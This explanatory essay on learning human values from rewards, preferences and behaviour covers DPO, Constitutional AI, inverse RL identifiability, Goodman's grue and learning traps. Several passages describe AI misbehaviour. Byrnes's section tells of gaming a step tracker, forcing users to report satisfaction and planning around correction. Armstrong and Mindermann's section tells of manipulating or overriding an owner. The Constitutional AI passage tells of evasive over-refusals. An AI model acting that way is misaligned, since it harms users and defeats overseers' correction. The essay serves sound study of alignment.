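The constant c depends on the request but not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so c cancels out, leaving only how far training has raised or lowered the chance of each answer.

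In the example, training raised the detour's chance from 0.10 to about 0.45 and lowered the direct plan's from 0.90 to about 0.55. With β = 0.5, the difference in reward is 0.5 × (log(0.45/0.10) − log(0.55/0.90)), or about 1, which is the gap the reward model started with. A gap of that size corresponds to a 73% chance that a judge prefers the detour.

Direct preference optimisation runs this calculation in reverse, starting from the judges' choices and adjusting the language model until the changes in its probabilities predict those choices. A comparison has more influence when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that the method did at least as well as the longer process at tasks such as summarising text and holding a conversation.

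The method saves a great deal of engineering, but it extracts no more information from a comparison than a reward model does. If the judges' choices are equally consistent with protecting the child and with liking courteous answers, the language model has no more basis than a reward model for telling the two apart.

### A judge with written principles

Human judgements are expensive to collect, and nobody can read tens of thousands of them and summarise them as a whole. Anthropic tried replacing some of them with a short list of principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, in which people still judge which answers are helpful, but a language model judges which are harmless.

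In the first stage of training, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a principle, and rewrites it. For example, if it has explained how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it points out that this invades the neighbour's privacy and rewrites the answer to advise against it. The engineers then train a model to give the rewritten answers straight away.

Next, a judge model reads a conversation, two possible answers and one of 16 principles, chosen at random. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The engineers record the probability that the judge assigns to each answer. They train a reward model on 182,831 of these AI judgements and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, then use reinforcement learning as before.

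Unlike a bare verdict, a principle can specify the quality that should decide a comparison, but it doesn't settle which facts bear on that quality. Whether a wise and ethical person would send the coffee past the sofa depends partly on the sleeping child, and the judge model has to identify that fact as relevant on its own. The principle also lists four qualities, so an answer might be preferred only for its politeness.

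The reward model doesn't receive the judge model's reasons, even when they are good. Bai and colleagues also had the judge write out its reasoning before choosing. This made larger models better at picking the right answer, but it pushed their probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the assistants trained on them gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore kept the recorded probabilities between 40% and 60%. Even if the judge wrote a paragraph about hot coffee and sleeping children, the reward model would receive only the figure of 60%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4.

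Human testers rated the resulting assistants as less harmful than ones trained on human judgements of harm. Part of the difference may come from a change in the testers' instructions. Anthropic had previously asked people to choose the more harmless answer, and they often chose "I can't answer that". It told the new testers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless. The earlier comparisons had taught models that people preferred evasive answers, but not that people preferred them only because they were harmless. With too much training, the new assistants became harsh or added stock phrases assuring users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

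### Rewarding the outcome

In mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the judge. It compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs tests on the code, and the result is the reward. According to *PaperGym* (2026), rewards of this kind have become the dominant way to train models to reason. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. Training makes an attempt more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. Every word in an attempt gets the same credit, so if a calculation contains two errors that cancel out, training reinforces both.

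These checks are reliable, but they cover only what someone decided to check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to verify an answer doesn't determine what to reward or by how much. Suppose the coffee robot earns 1 point whenever a full mug reaches the desk and 0 otherwise. It can carry hot coffee past the child's head for months and earn the point every time. If it spills some on the child, it gets the same 0 as for a spill on the carpet.

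For tasks that no program can check, engineers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. In *RubricHub* (2026), an AI judge assesses the criteria that require understanding, and simple rules check the rest. Engineers first use the scores to pick out good answers for the model to imitate, then use them as rewards for reinforcement learning.

A rubric for the coffee plan might give 3 points for keeping hot drinks away from people, 2 for speed and 1 for courtesy. The rubric comes closer to stating a reason than a comparison does. But somebody has to think of the danger to people before writing it, and reinforcement learning uses only the total score. A plan could score 3 by being safe but slow and curt, or by being fast and polite but taking the coffee past the child.

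### How laboratories combine these signals

Preference-based reward models apply to almost any task but are hard to inspect. Outcome checks are dependable, but they work only when a program can check the outcome. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) makes this comparison and notes that developers' recent technical reports describe using rubrics, AI judges and programmed checks in large-scale training.

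*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such combination. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, each through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Rules and test cases provide the rewards where answers are easy to check. For answers that are harder to check, DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model, which learns from human comparisons to give each answer a single score. Instead, the model being trained also evaluates answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its evaluations.

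DeepSeek reports that this takes only a small set of human annotations, because the model can use its own reasoning to extend them to new tasks. But using the model as its own judge makes its judgments less independent, since a model that fails to account for the child when it writes a plan could easily make the same mistake when it grades the plan.

The company then merges the specialists into one model. The new model writes answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word) towards those of the specialists. This gives far more detailed guidance than one score for a whole answer. But the new model is still learning what a specialist would write, so it can pick up any mistake in what the specialists learned to value.

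OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target for training and a standard for testing. OpenAI explains there that no single method can teach everything in the Spec. Following instructions, staying within safety limits and expressing uncertainty often need different techniques, which fail in different ways. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. A language model that learned to recommend the detour because judges like polite answers would be an example.

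In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec also contains worked examples. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach what to do in difficult cases. If a plan is dangerous, slow and rude, everyone can agree to reject it, but their agreement doesn't show which fault matters most.

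## Can enough data settle what a person values?

The Bayesian robot watched a hundred detours past both the laptop and the child and learned nothing about which of them its owner minds, but it learned a great deal from one detour with the laptop gone. The kind of data can therefore matter more than the amount. To study the kind alone, theorists suppose that the amount is unlimited, so that the robot could watch its owner for ever or collect every comparison that anyone could make. They call a reward function identifiable from a kind of data if it is the only one that would fit an unlimited amount of it.

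### What unlimited observation leaves open

Behaviour alone does not identify a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) call the key issue "degeneracy", meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but it is a convention and gives no evidence for the function chosen. Abbeel and Ng's program used a similar convention, and it first inferred that the owner liked longer walks.

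Noisy choices reveal more, because someone who takes the detour 95% of the time is not indifferent. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that even knowing the exact probability of every choice leaves part of the reward undetermined. Suppose the living room has 10 positions, with 4 possible moves from each. A reward function then has 40 numbers, one for each move from each position. The owner's behaviour gives the probability of each move, but the four probabilities at a position must sum to 1, so only three of them are independent. The robot therefore learns 30 independent numbers, and 10 remain free, one for each position.

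Every reward function that fits has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v at the next position)

Here π(a|s) is the chance that she makes move a at position s, λ is the amount of noise in her choices, and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The term v(s) is the value to her of being at position s, including everything she can expect afterwards. The robot can choose any numbers for v and still get a reward function that predicts her behaviour perfectly, so her behaviour doesn't show whether she steps towards the window because she likes the step or because of where it leads.

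Theorists call this freedom potential shaping. Ignoring γ, suppose the robot adds 3 points for arriving at the window and deducts 3 for leaving it. The points cancel on any route past the window, so the owner would behave exactly as before, but anyone reading the reward function would think she loved the window. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this as a fact about the model of choice that no better estimation method can change.

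*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions cannot be distinguished using various kinds of data, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose.

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of someone who always chooses best | Almost everything except which moves are best |
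| Behaviour of someone who chooses noisily | Potential shaping, and how a move's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | A limited kind of potential shaping, and rewards in situations that never arise |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only rewards for events that cannot happen |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | At least the overall scale, and in some environments the relative sizes of rewards |

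Judges who never make mistakes reveal only the order of the scores. When judges do make mistakes, how often they disagree also shows how far apart the scores are, provided the mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly.

Skalse and colleagues assign each situation a separate reward. If the laptop and the sleeping child are both there every morning, the situation with only the child never arises, and the data provide very little information about its reward. A robot that works with features can apply a feature's learned weight in a different room, but its list of features determines what it can transfer. Skalse and colleagues note that when a robot learns in one set of situations and works in a very different one, the reward it uses depends mostly on its inductive bias.

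### Harmless at home, harmful elsewhere

An ambiguity does no harm if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The invented love of the window is harmless, and so is doubling every reward. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are good enough if the robot will work in the same environment and only has to find the best behaviour. Error-free comparisons are an exception. They might show that the owner prefers a short trip without a spill to the detour, and the detour to a spill on the child, but not whether she would accept a one-in-ten risk of a spill or only one in a million.

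An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can matter in a new one. Suppose the laptop has gone for good, and the owner knows that one mug in ten would spill on the short route past the child. She may put a penalty of 5 points on that route because any trip past the sofa could wake the child, or she may mind only spills, at 50 points each. The average penalty is 5 points either way, so she behaves the same, and a robot carrying the same mug should take the detour in both cases. Then she buys a mug with a lid, which cuts the risk of a spill to one in a hundred. If she was worried about waking the child, the penalty is still 5 points, and the robot should still take the detour of two extra metres. If she minded only spills, the average penalty is now half a point, and the robot should take the short route.

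In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that this problem is general. They measure how much two reward functions differ on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behaviours in the same order. Under the standard models of choice, any behaviour the robot observes fits at least two reward functions that differ by 1 once the environment changes, even slightly.

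A small change can do this when extreme rewards happen to cancel. Suppose a reward function gives 1,000 points for passing the child without a spill and deducts 9,000 for a spill. At ten spills per hundred passes, the average is zero, so these rewards have no effect on what the owner does. At eleven, the average is −100, which outweighs everything else in the room. Reversing the signs of both rewards leaves the first average at zero but changes the second to +100.

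Few people have values like these, and a designer can exclude them by letting the reward depend only on where someone is and what she does, not on what happens next. This makes this kind of cancelling impossible. But the rule also excludes the ordinary reward function of an owner who deducts 50 points when coffee spills. Skalse and Abate warn that such restrictions help only if they allow the true reward function.

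They also prove that no inductive bias can make the ambiguity harmless in every case. If two owners would produce identical data but need different treatment, a bias that leads the robot to the right conclusion about one will make it wrong about the other.

### When the model of choice is wrong

All these results assume that the robot is right about how people choose. In their shorter paper, Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of error. In the longer one, they work out which errors the usual assumptions are robust to.

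The noisy-choice assumption works fairly well if the robot only needs to find the best behaviour in the environment where it learned. The owner then has to take the best available step more often than any other in every situation, but her mistakes can follow any pattern. This is still demanding, since someone who routinely cuts past the sofa when she is late, and regrets it, doesn't meet the condition. If the robot has to rank all behaviours correctly, it can be wrong about how noisy her choices are but about nothing else. A robot that assumes she always chooses the best option has no such margin for error.

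None of the standard models is robust to even a tiny error in the assumptions about how the person weighs later rewards or how the environment responds to her actions. Small errors in recording her behaviour can also seriously distort conclusions about her values. Suppose the two routes are equally long and the owner dislikes passing the child by 0.01 points. She takes the detour 50.25% of the time. If she liked passing the child by the same amount, she would take it 49.75% of the time. If a camera records one detour in a hundred as the route past the child, her dislike will therefore look like a liking.

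Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on reward functions close to zero, which may be rare. An owner who minds by 5 points is in no danger from that camera. But excluding very small reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward function as large as you like without changing anyone's choices.

### Three explanations of one detour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a robot that assumes nothing about how a person chooses and tries to learn this along with what she values. They describe the person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains both her good sense and her mistakes. The robot sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

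Suppose again that the owner subtracts 5 points from a route for passing the child and 1 point for each metre. The short route scores −9 and the detour −6, so she takes the detour. At least two other explanations fit her choice equally well.

| Explanation | Short route | Detour | How she chooses | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | −9 | −6 | Takes the higher score | The detour |
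| Anti-rational | 9 | 6 | Takes the lower score | The short route, past the child |
| No reward at all | 0 | 0 | Takes the detour regardless | Either |

Adding noise to their choices doesn't help distinguish the two owners. If the anti-rational owner takes the lower-scoring route as reliably as the rational owner takes the higher-scoring one, both choose the detour with probability 0.953.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Their one-line proof is that, whatever the reward function, some planner ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. They also include an earlier result that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. In the example of the two routes, a robot that always takes the detour loses 3 points if its owner is anti-rational, and one that always takes the short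 route loses 3 if she is rational. Tossing a coin reduces the average loss to 1.5 in either case, which is the lowest average loss the robot can guarantee.

A reversed reward function can fit a person's behavior without the person being perverse. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that he holds the winning cards. These two reward functions are exact opposites, and Alice's call is sensible under both.

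### Why the simplest explanation is no help

It is tempting to dismiss the anti-rational owner as a silly hypothesis and tell the robot to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the simplicity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can also generate it, with one extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
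2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into an explanation with no reward, in which the planner is "do this" and the reward is always zero. A few different lines give a perfectly rational person who earns 1 point for whatever she actually does, or an anti-rational one who loses 1 point for it.
3. These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. A sensible explanation has to contain more, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to capture that difference.

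Armstrong and Mindermann present the last step as a conjecture, supported by evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. Someone could reject it and hold that the sensible explanation is also very simple. That still wouldn't rule out the reversed explanation, which needs only a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner. Those few symbols might decide between the two explanations, but they would favour whichever sign the programming language made shorter, which has nothing to do with what the owner wants.

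Counting the program's running time doesn't help either, nor does requiring simplicity only of the reward or only of the planner. The simplest reward is zero everywhere, and a planner that picks the highest score is about as simple as one that picks the lowest. Simplicity has helped with a narrower problem, in which the model of how the person chooses is given. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes such a model and uses a preference for sparse reward functions, which are zero almost everywhere, to choose among those that fit. Without that model, sparsity can't determine the sign of the reward function, because a reward function and its negative have the same number of zeros.

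### Emeralds and ugly ducklings

Philosophers knew long before reward learning that evidence alone doesn't determine how to generalise. Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports predicting that the next emerald dug up after that date will be green and predicting that it will be blue. Similarly, every detour in December is consistent with the owner avoiding whatever is a child until New Year's Day and a laptop from then on.

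"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". Armstrong and Mindermann face the same difficulty because the length of a program depends on the programming language. They concede that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, and they have to assume a "reasonable" language, although nobody has settled what makes one reasonable.

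Satosi Watanabe proved a related result in the 1960s, the ugly duckling theorem. For example, there are eight ways to pick out none, some or all of a child, a cat and a laptop, and each can be treated as a predicate. Two of these predicates cover both the child and the cat, since one covers only that pair and another covers all three. The same is true of the other two pairs. By this count, any two distinct things are as similar as any other two. The child resembles the cat more than it resembles the laptop only if some predicates, such as "is alive", count for more than others, such as "is a child or a laptop".

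These results, like Mitchell's argument about the blocks, show that a learner needs some bias, but they don't show that the bias must be moral. A robot that gave extra weight to "is alive" would group the child with the cat without caring what happened to either.

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is also harder than Goodman's in one respect, because no future behaviour can show whether the owner is rational or anti-rational. Both hypotheses predict the same actions. In Goodman's problem, examining a single emerald after the date arrives can rule out either the green hypothesis or the grue one, though new rivals with later dates remain.

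### Watching people in many settings

One reply is that a robot can learn from more than one environment, and Cao and colleagues prove that two can be enough. If a noisy chooser has the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or if two people share a reward function but weigh later rewards differently, their behaviour identifies that function up to an added constant, which affects no choices. In the living room with 10 positions, each environment leaves 10 numbers free. Both sets of numbers must produce the same 40 rewards, which gives 40 equations for 20 unknowns.

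With the lidded mug, an owner who worries about waking the child will still take the detour 95% of the time, while one who minds only spills will now take it 18% of the time. The robot would learn more from a few mornings with the new mug than from years with the old one. Cao and colleagues warn, though, that if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating behaviour become large errors in the reward.

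Some values can't be learned from behavior in any environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that the reward can't be identified from any number of experts if part of the situation, such as the weather, develops independently of what anyone does. The owner may care a great deal whether it rains, but if she can't affect the rain, her choices won't show that she cares. This matters only if a machine can control something she couldn't.

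Rolland and colleagues also show that the reward is easier to identify when the learner considers fewer features. A short list of features rules out many rival explanations in advance, but it may also rule out the true one. The learner doesn't always need to identify the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee good behaviour in a new one even when several reward functions still fit the data.

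None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann, because the proofs assume the noisy-choice model. An anti-rational owner with the opposite reward would behave just like the noisily rational owner in each setting, whether with the lid on, with the laptop in a drawer, or in another house.

### Assuming that people mostly get what they want

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions": beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Even the weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance lets the robot rule out both the anti-rational owner and the one with no reward. This assumption does not mention children, harm or anything else of moral importance. The theorem is therefore good evidence that value learning needs a bias about how people pursue their aims, but it gives no support to the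 view that value learning needs a bias towards moral features.

A weak assumption will not distinguish every mistake from a value. Suppose the owner walks past the sofa with a full mug while talking on the phone. The robot could conclude that she was distracted, or that the child matters less to her during phone calls. Most people watching would say she was distracted. Armstrong and Mindermann take such agreement to show that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

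It is less clear how much people must share. The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from someone else's behaviour, but people also know from their own experience what it is like to want something and to make mistakes. Assuming that others are roughly like them might be enough to get them started. A robot has no such experience, though a language model can learn from people's writing how they judge each other's mistakes. Its designers would still be assuming that those judgements are a good guide to what people value.

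### Concepts that different learners share

Another reply starts from the fact that nobody thinks in terms of grue. Goodman's answer was that people rely on predicates with a record of use in past predictions, which "green" has and "grue" lacks. W. V. Quine added, in "Natural Kinds" (1969), that evolution would favour creatures whose sense of similarity suited the world. More recently, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a "natural abstraction hypothesis", that many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts because those concepts are good summaries for predicting the world.

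If this is right, a robot may not need anyone to put the child on a list. Children move, cry and alter everyone's plans, so any learner that tries to predict a household has reason to form a concept of them. It has little reason to form an unnatural concept, such as things that are children until New Year's Day. But laptops and spilling are as natural as concepts as children and waking someone. The robot can use shared concepts to identify what might matter to the owner, but not to determine how much each thing matters. Nor can it use them to determine whether the owner wants something or wants to avoid it, since the rational and anti-rational explanations use the same concepts.

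A defender could say that "wanting" and "making a mistake" are natural concepts too, because they predict people better than any list of habits. This seems plausible, and it exposes a gap in the argument from simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the lengths of explanations, but the shortest program for the owner's behaviour might compute what she wants and then choose actions based on the result. If so, someone could find her reward by inspecting the program.

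Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this possibility using the example of Alice. If she calculates the odds from the cards and calls when she expects to win, she is after the money, but if she judges Bob's manner and calls when she expects to lose, she is after Bob. To read her thoughts this way, an observer has to know that a particular part of her brain represents her chance of winning. Shared concepts might make that much easier to work out, but the observer would still need some rule for matching parts of her brain to their meanings.

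### Acting while still unsure

A robot can sometimes act well without settling what its owner values. If the reward functions that still fit the data differ only by potential shaping, it can use any of them at home. If it can't tell whether the owner is concerned about the laptop or the child, it can take the detour whenever either is present, which adds two metres to its route.

This kind of caution fails if the possibility that the owner is anti-rational has not been ruled out, because every precaution that protects a rational owner harms an anti-rational one, and vice versa. If the two possibilities get equal weight, all the scores cancel to zero. Asking the owner doesn't help either, since someone who always picks what she likes least would presumably also give the wrong answer.

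Armstrong and Mindermann point out a different danger with machines that can influence people. If a robot gives even a small probability to a reward function that is very easy to satisfy, its best plan may be to turn its owner into someone who acts on that function. If she often fails to get what she wants, a robot that maximises her inferred reward can also do better by taking over her decisions.

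## Why can a learner with plenty of experience miss what matters?

A robot could watch its owner forever and still not know everything about her values. But it can also act and see what happens. If it carries coffee past the sofa and spills some on the child, the child screams and the owner comes running. This gives the robot evidence that no recording of the owner's detours contained, and it might learn from it even if nobody had mentioned the child.

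### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), two pioneers of reinforcement learning, make this case for AI in general in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that training on human writing and judgements limits AI to roughly what people already know, and that agents will go further by learning mainly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, and generated a hundred million more by trial and error.

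"Welcome to the Era of Experience" criticizes preference comparisons because the judge decides before seeing the results, which the paper calls "prejudgement". For example, an expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, but someone who eats it knows. The paper argues that agents should learn from "grounded" rewards, which are signals from the world such as exam results, a resting heart rate or the eater's opinion of the cake.

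Any one of these signals would make a poor goal by itself, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that the user can steer. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a reward. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user is. If an agent began to turn everything into paperclips, people's alarm would change its reward before it got far. Silver and Sutton add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

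This would help the coffee robot a lot. It could take the short route once with the laptop gone and see how its owner reacted. It would still need a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, that a scream or a complaint counts against whatever the robot has just done, but few people would dispute that assumption.

### Knowing what people want without caring

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience. But he argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan would produce agents indifferent to whether people live or die. An agent can raise any measured signal in ways nobody wanted. If its reward depends on the steps a wearable tracker records, it can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If its reward depends on the user's satisfaction,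 it can force the user to report being satisfied. Adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help if every mixture has this fault. Engineers can correct today's agents after they misbehave, but a capable enough agent would foresee the correction and plan around it.

Byrnes also doubts that an agent would come to care about people by observing them. Suppose you see Ahmed wait in a queue and get an ice cream. You have learned what he wants and what the queue leads to, but this gives you no reason to join it unless you already like ice cream. Most people do pick up a little of the desire as well as the facts, because they have an innate drive to fit in and follow norms. An agent without that drive could learn exactly what hurts a child without caring whether the child is hurt. Byrnes thinks something in the human brain's reward function makes kindness seem good in itself, and says nobody yet knows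 how it works.

This argument supports building in a source of concern for people, which is different from a tendency to notice particular features. It applies mainly to agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks language models are kinder than such agents would be because they take most of their tendencies from human writing. Silver and Sutton could reply that the user's feedback does for their agent what innate drives do for people. The disagreement then depends on whether any feedback signal stays trustworthy once a capable agent is trying to raise it, and Silver and Sutton's sketch is too brief to show that theirs would.

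Even if the reward is exactly right and falls whenever the child comes to harm, the robot may still not learn that the child matters. People with decades of practice and honest feedback fail in the same way.

### What the farmer does not record

*Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) explains such failures with a model of a farmer. Many inputs might affect his crop, such as spacing, planting time and the size of his seedlings, and he can't keep track of them all. A plot's yield is the sum of each input's contribution, plus luck. The farmer starts with a probability that each input matters. Attending to an input takes time and mental effort.

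If he attends to an input, he chooses its level and remembers it. If he doesn't, he sets the level at random, and afterwards he remembers the yield but not the level that produced it. He farms a great many plots for two seasons, so he could learn everything he needs in the first season and use it in the second. Hanna and colleagues prove the following (their Proposition 1):

- If attention is free, the farmer finds the best level of every input.
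- If attention has any cost, then whatever the crop, there are starting beliefs that will leave him using the wrong level of some input. There is no upper limit on what this can cost him.
- He goes wrong only on inputs that he did not attend to in the first season.

As a simplified example, suppose that attending to seedling size would take effort that the farmer values at 3, and that he sees a 2% chance that getting size right would bring him 100. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is less than 3, so he ignores size. If he instead saw a 0.02% chance of gaining 10,000, the expected benefit would still be 2, and he would still ignore it. Both decisions are sensible given what he believes, but if size does matter, he gives up a net gain of 97 in the first case and 9,997 in the second.

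Unlike the robot that had no feature for the child, the farmer has not ruled out the true explanation. But he has no evidence that could raise his 2%, because he remembers yields and not seedling sizes, even though he knows that seedlings vary in size. Hanna and colleagues compare him to the doctors who dismissed hand-washing long after others had suggested that it might affect how many mothers died.

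Because the farmer pays no attention to size, his seedlings vary, and he could learn from his own plots which size grows best. Hanna and colleagues prove that a summary of last season's results, showing which level of each input did best and what it yielded, would be enough for him to get every input right.

### Eighteen years of seaweed

They tested the model on seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, who had been growing the crop for 18 years on average. The farmers cut part of each harvest into pieces, called pods, and tie them to lines in shallow water to grow again. Of 489 farmers, 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size. But 99% could say how far apart they set their lines.

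The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 farmers, they sorted the farmer's own pods into small, medium and large and planted each group separately. They estimated that the typical farmer could have earned about 7% more by always using the best of the three sizes instead of his usual mixture. The other 52 farmers tried a range of set weights, some outside their normal range, and their estimated gain was about 38%. (Both figures are projections from trial yields. Nobody measured later incomes.) Farmers did keep track of the distance between pods, and they already used about 15 centimetres, which was better than 20 for 80% of those tested.

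The farmers saw or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, so they had all the raw results. In the next growing cycle, their pods were the size the researchers would have expected without a trial. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of his own results, with the best size marked, and talked him through it. Two months later, the farmers' average pod size had increased by about 7 grams relative to that of farmers without a trial. Pods averaged 106 grams at the start.

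The 7-gram effect is weak evidence on its own, because it is significant only at the 10% level and falls short of that when the analysis allows for fixed differences between farmers. The evidence that the table did more than the trial is stronger (p = 0.003, or 0.015 with that allowance). It's less clear why the table worked. It drew the farmers' attention to pod size, but it also gave them the answer, and someone sat down with them to explain it. Only telling them to watch their pod size might have achieved much less.

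Still, the farmers had the data all along, and more of the same data changed little. This supports the view that learning about a feature can depend on already attending to it. But these farmers seem to have acquired that attention from a table after 18 years without it, so the evidence doesn't show that it has to be innate.

### Beliefs that prevent their own correction

The farmers generated the evidence they needed but didn't record it. A learner that records everything can still miss evidence by avoiding the situations that would provide it. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call the result a learning trap, a false belief that persists despite long experience.

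Their experiments use a game with cartoon bees. The bees differ in four ways, including whether they have spots or stripes and whether they have antennae. The dangerous bees are those with two particular features together, such as spots and antennae. In one version, a player gains 1 point for approaching a friendly bee and loses 5 for approaching a dangerous one. A player who stays away scores 0 and doesn't find out whether the bee was dangerous.

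There are 16 kinds of bee, 4 of them dangerous. A player who approaches them all loses 8 points a round, and one who knows the rule gains 12. Suppose a few early stings lead a player to conclude that all spotted bees are dangerous. She avoids all 8 spotted kinds, approaches the other 8, and gains 8 points a round. She never gets stung again, so she has no reason to doubt her rule and never learns that the 4 kinds with spots and no antennae are friendly. About 45% of players in the 2018 experiments ended up with a one-feature rule like hers, and only about 20% found the correct one.

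*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) isolates the cause with a computer simulation. It uses a standard model of how people learn categories, and varies both the model's attention and the feedback it receives.

| Feedback | Attention shifts to useful features | Attention stays equal |
|---|---|---|
| Only on bees approached | Falls into the trap | Learns slowly, ends near the best score |
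| On every bee | Quickly reaches the best score | Does poorly, avoids too many bees |
| On as many bees as in the top row, picked at random | No trap | Not tested |

So the trap occurs only when the learner's attention narrows and its feedback depends on its own choices. The same amount of feedback spread at random over the bees prevents the trap, so a lack of information doesn't cause it. When the program got feedback on every bee, narrowing its attention helped.

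Traps like this preserve mistaken fears much better than mistaken confidence. A player who wrongly thinks a bee is friendly approaches it, gets stung and learns. In the living room, a robot that wrongly avoids the window could go on avoiding it for years. A robot that wrongly thinks it is safe to pass the child will eventually burn the child and discover its mistake. But if the lidded mug spills on one pass in a hundred, the robot has a 61% chance of making 50 passes without an accident, and each uneventful pass looks like more evidence that the route is safe. After the accident, the robot still has to work out whether the problem was the child, the rug or the mug.

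### Looking more widely, or asking someone

*Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* reports two experiments in which people who had settled on an overly simple rule seldom noticed when the correct rule later changed, even when the researchers had primed them to expect a change.

Children seem to be less prone to such traps. Liquin and Gopnik (2022) found that children explored more and learned more than adults in a game of this type. Blanco, Turner and Sloutsky (2023) argued that children are also protected because they spread their attention over more features than adults do. Neither habit favours any particular kind of feature. A learner with both habits could discover that children matter the same way it discovered that antennae do, without any moral bias.

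But the bees have only four two-valued features, which make 16 kinds of bee, and a player can meet each kind several times in a few minutes. Twenty such features would make more than a million kinds. Niv, Daniel and colleagues start from this problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms*: reinforcement learning scales badly as the number of features grows. When there are many features, people have to learn about a few and ignore the rest, so a good guess about which kinds of feature tend to matter becomes much more valuable.

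Learners can get such a guess from other people. In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), trapped players watched a partner's choices, but not what the partner won or lost. The partner was really a computer program. Of 25 trapped players whose partner followed the correct rule, a third worked it out, compared with none of the 19 who went on alone. In another experiment, the players also read a description of the partner's rule, such as "Avoid bees with both antennae and dots on their body", and 80% learned it.

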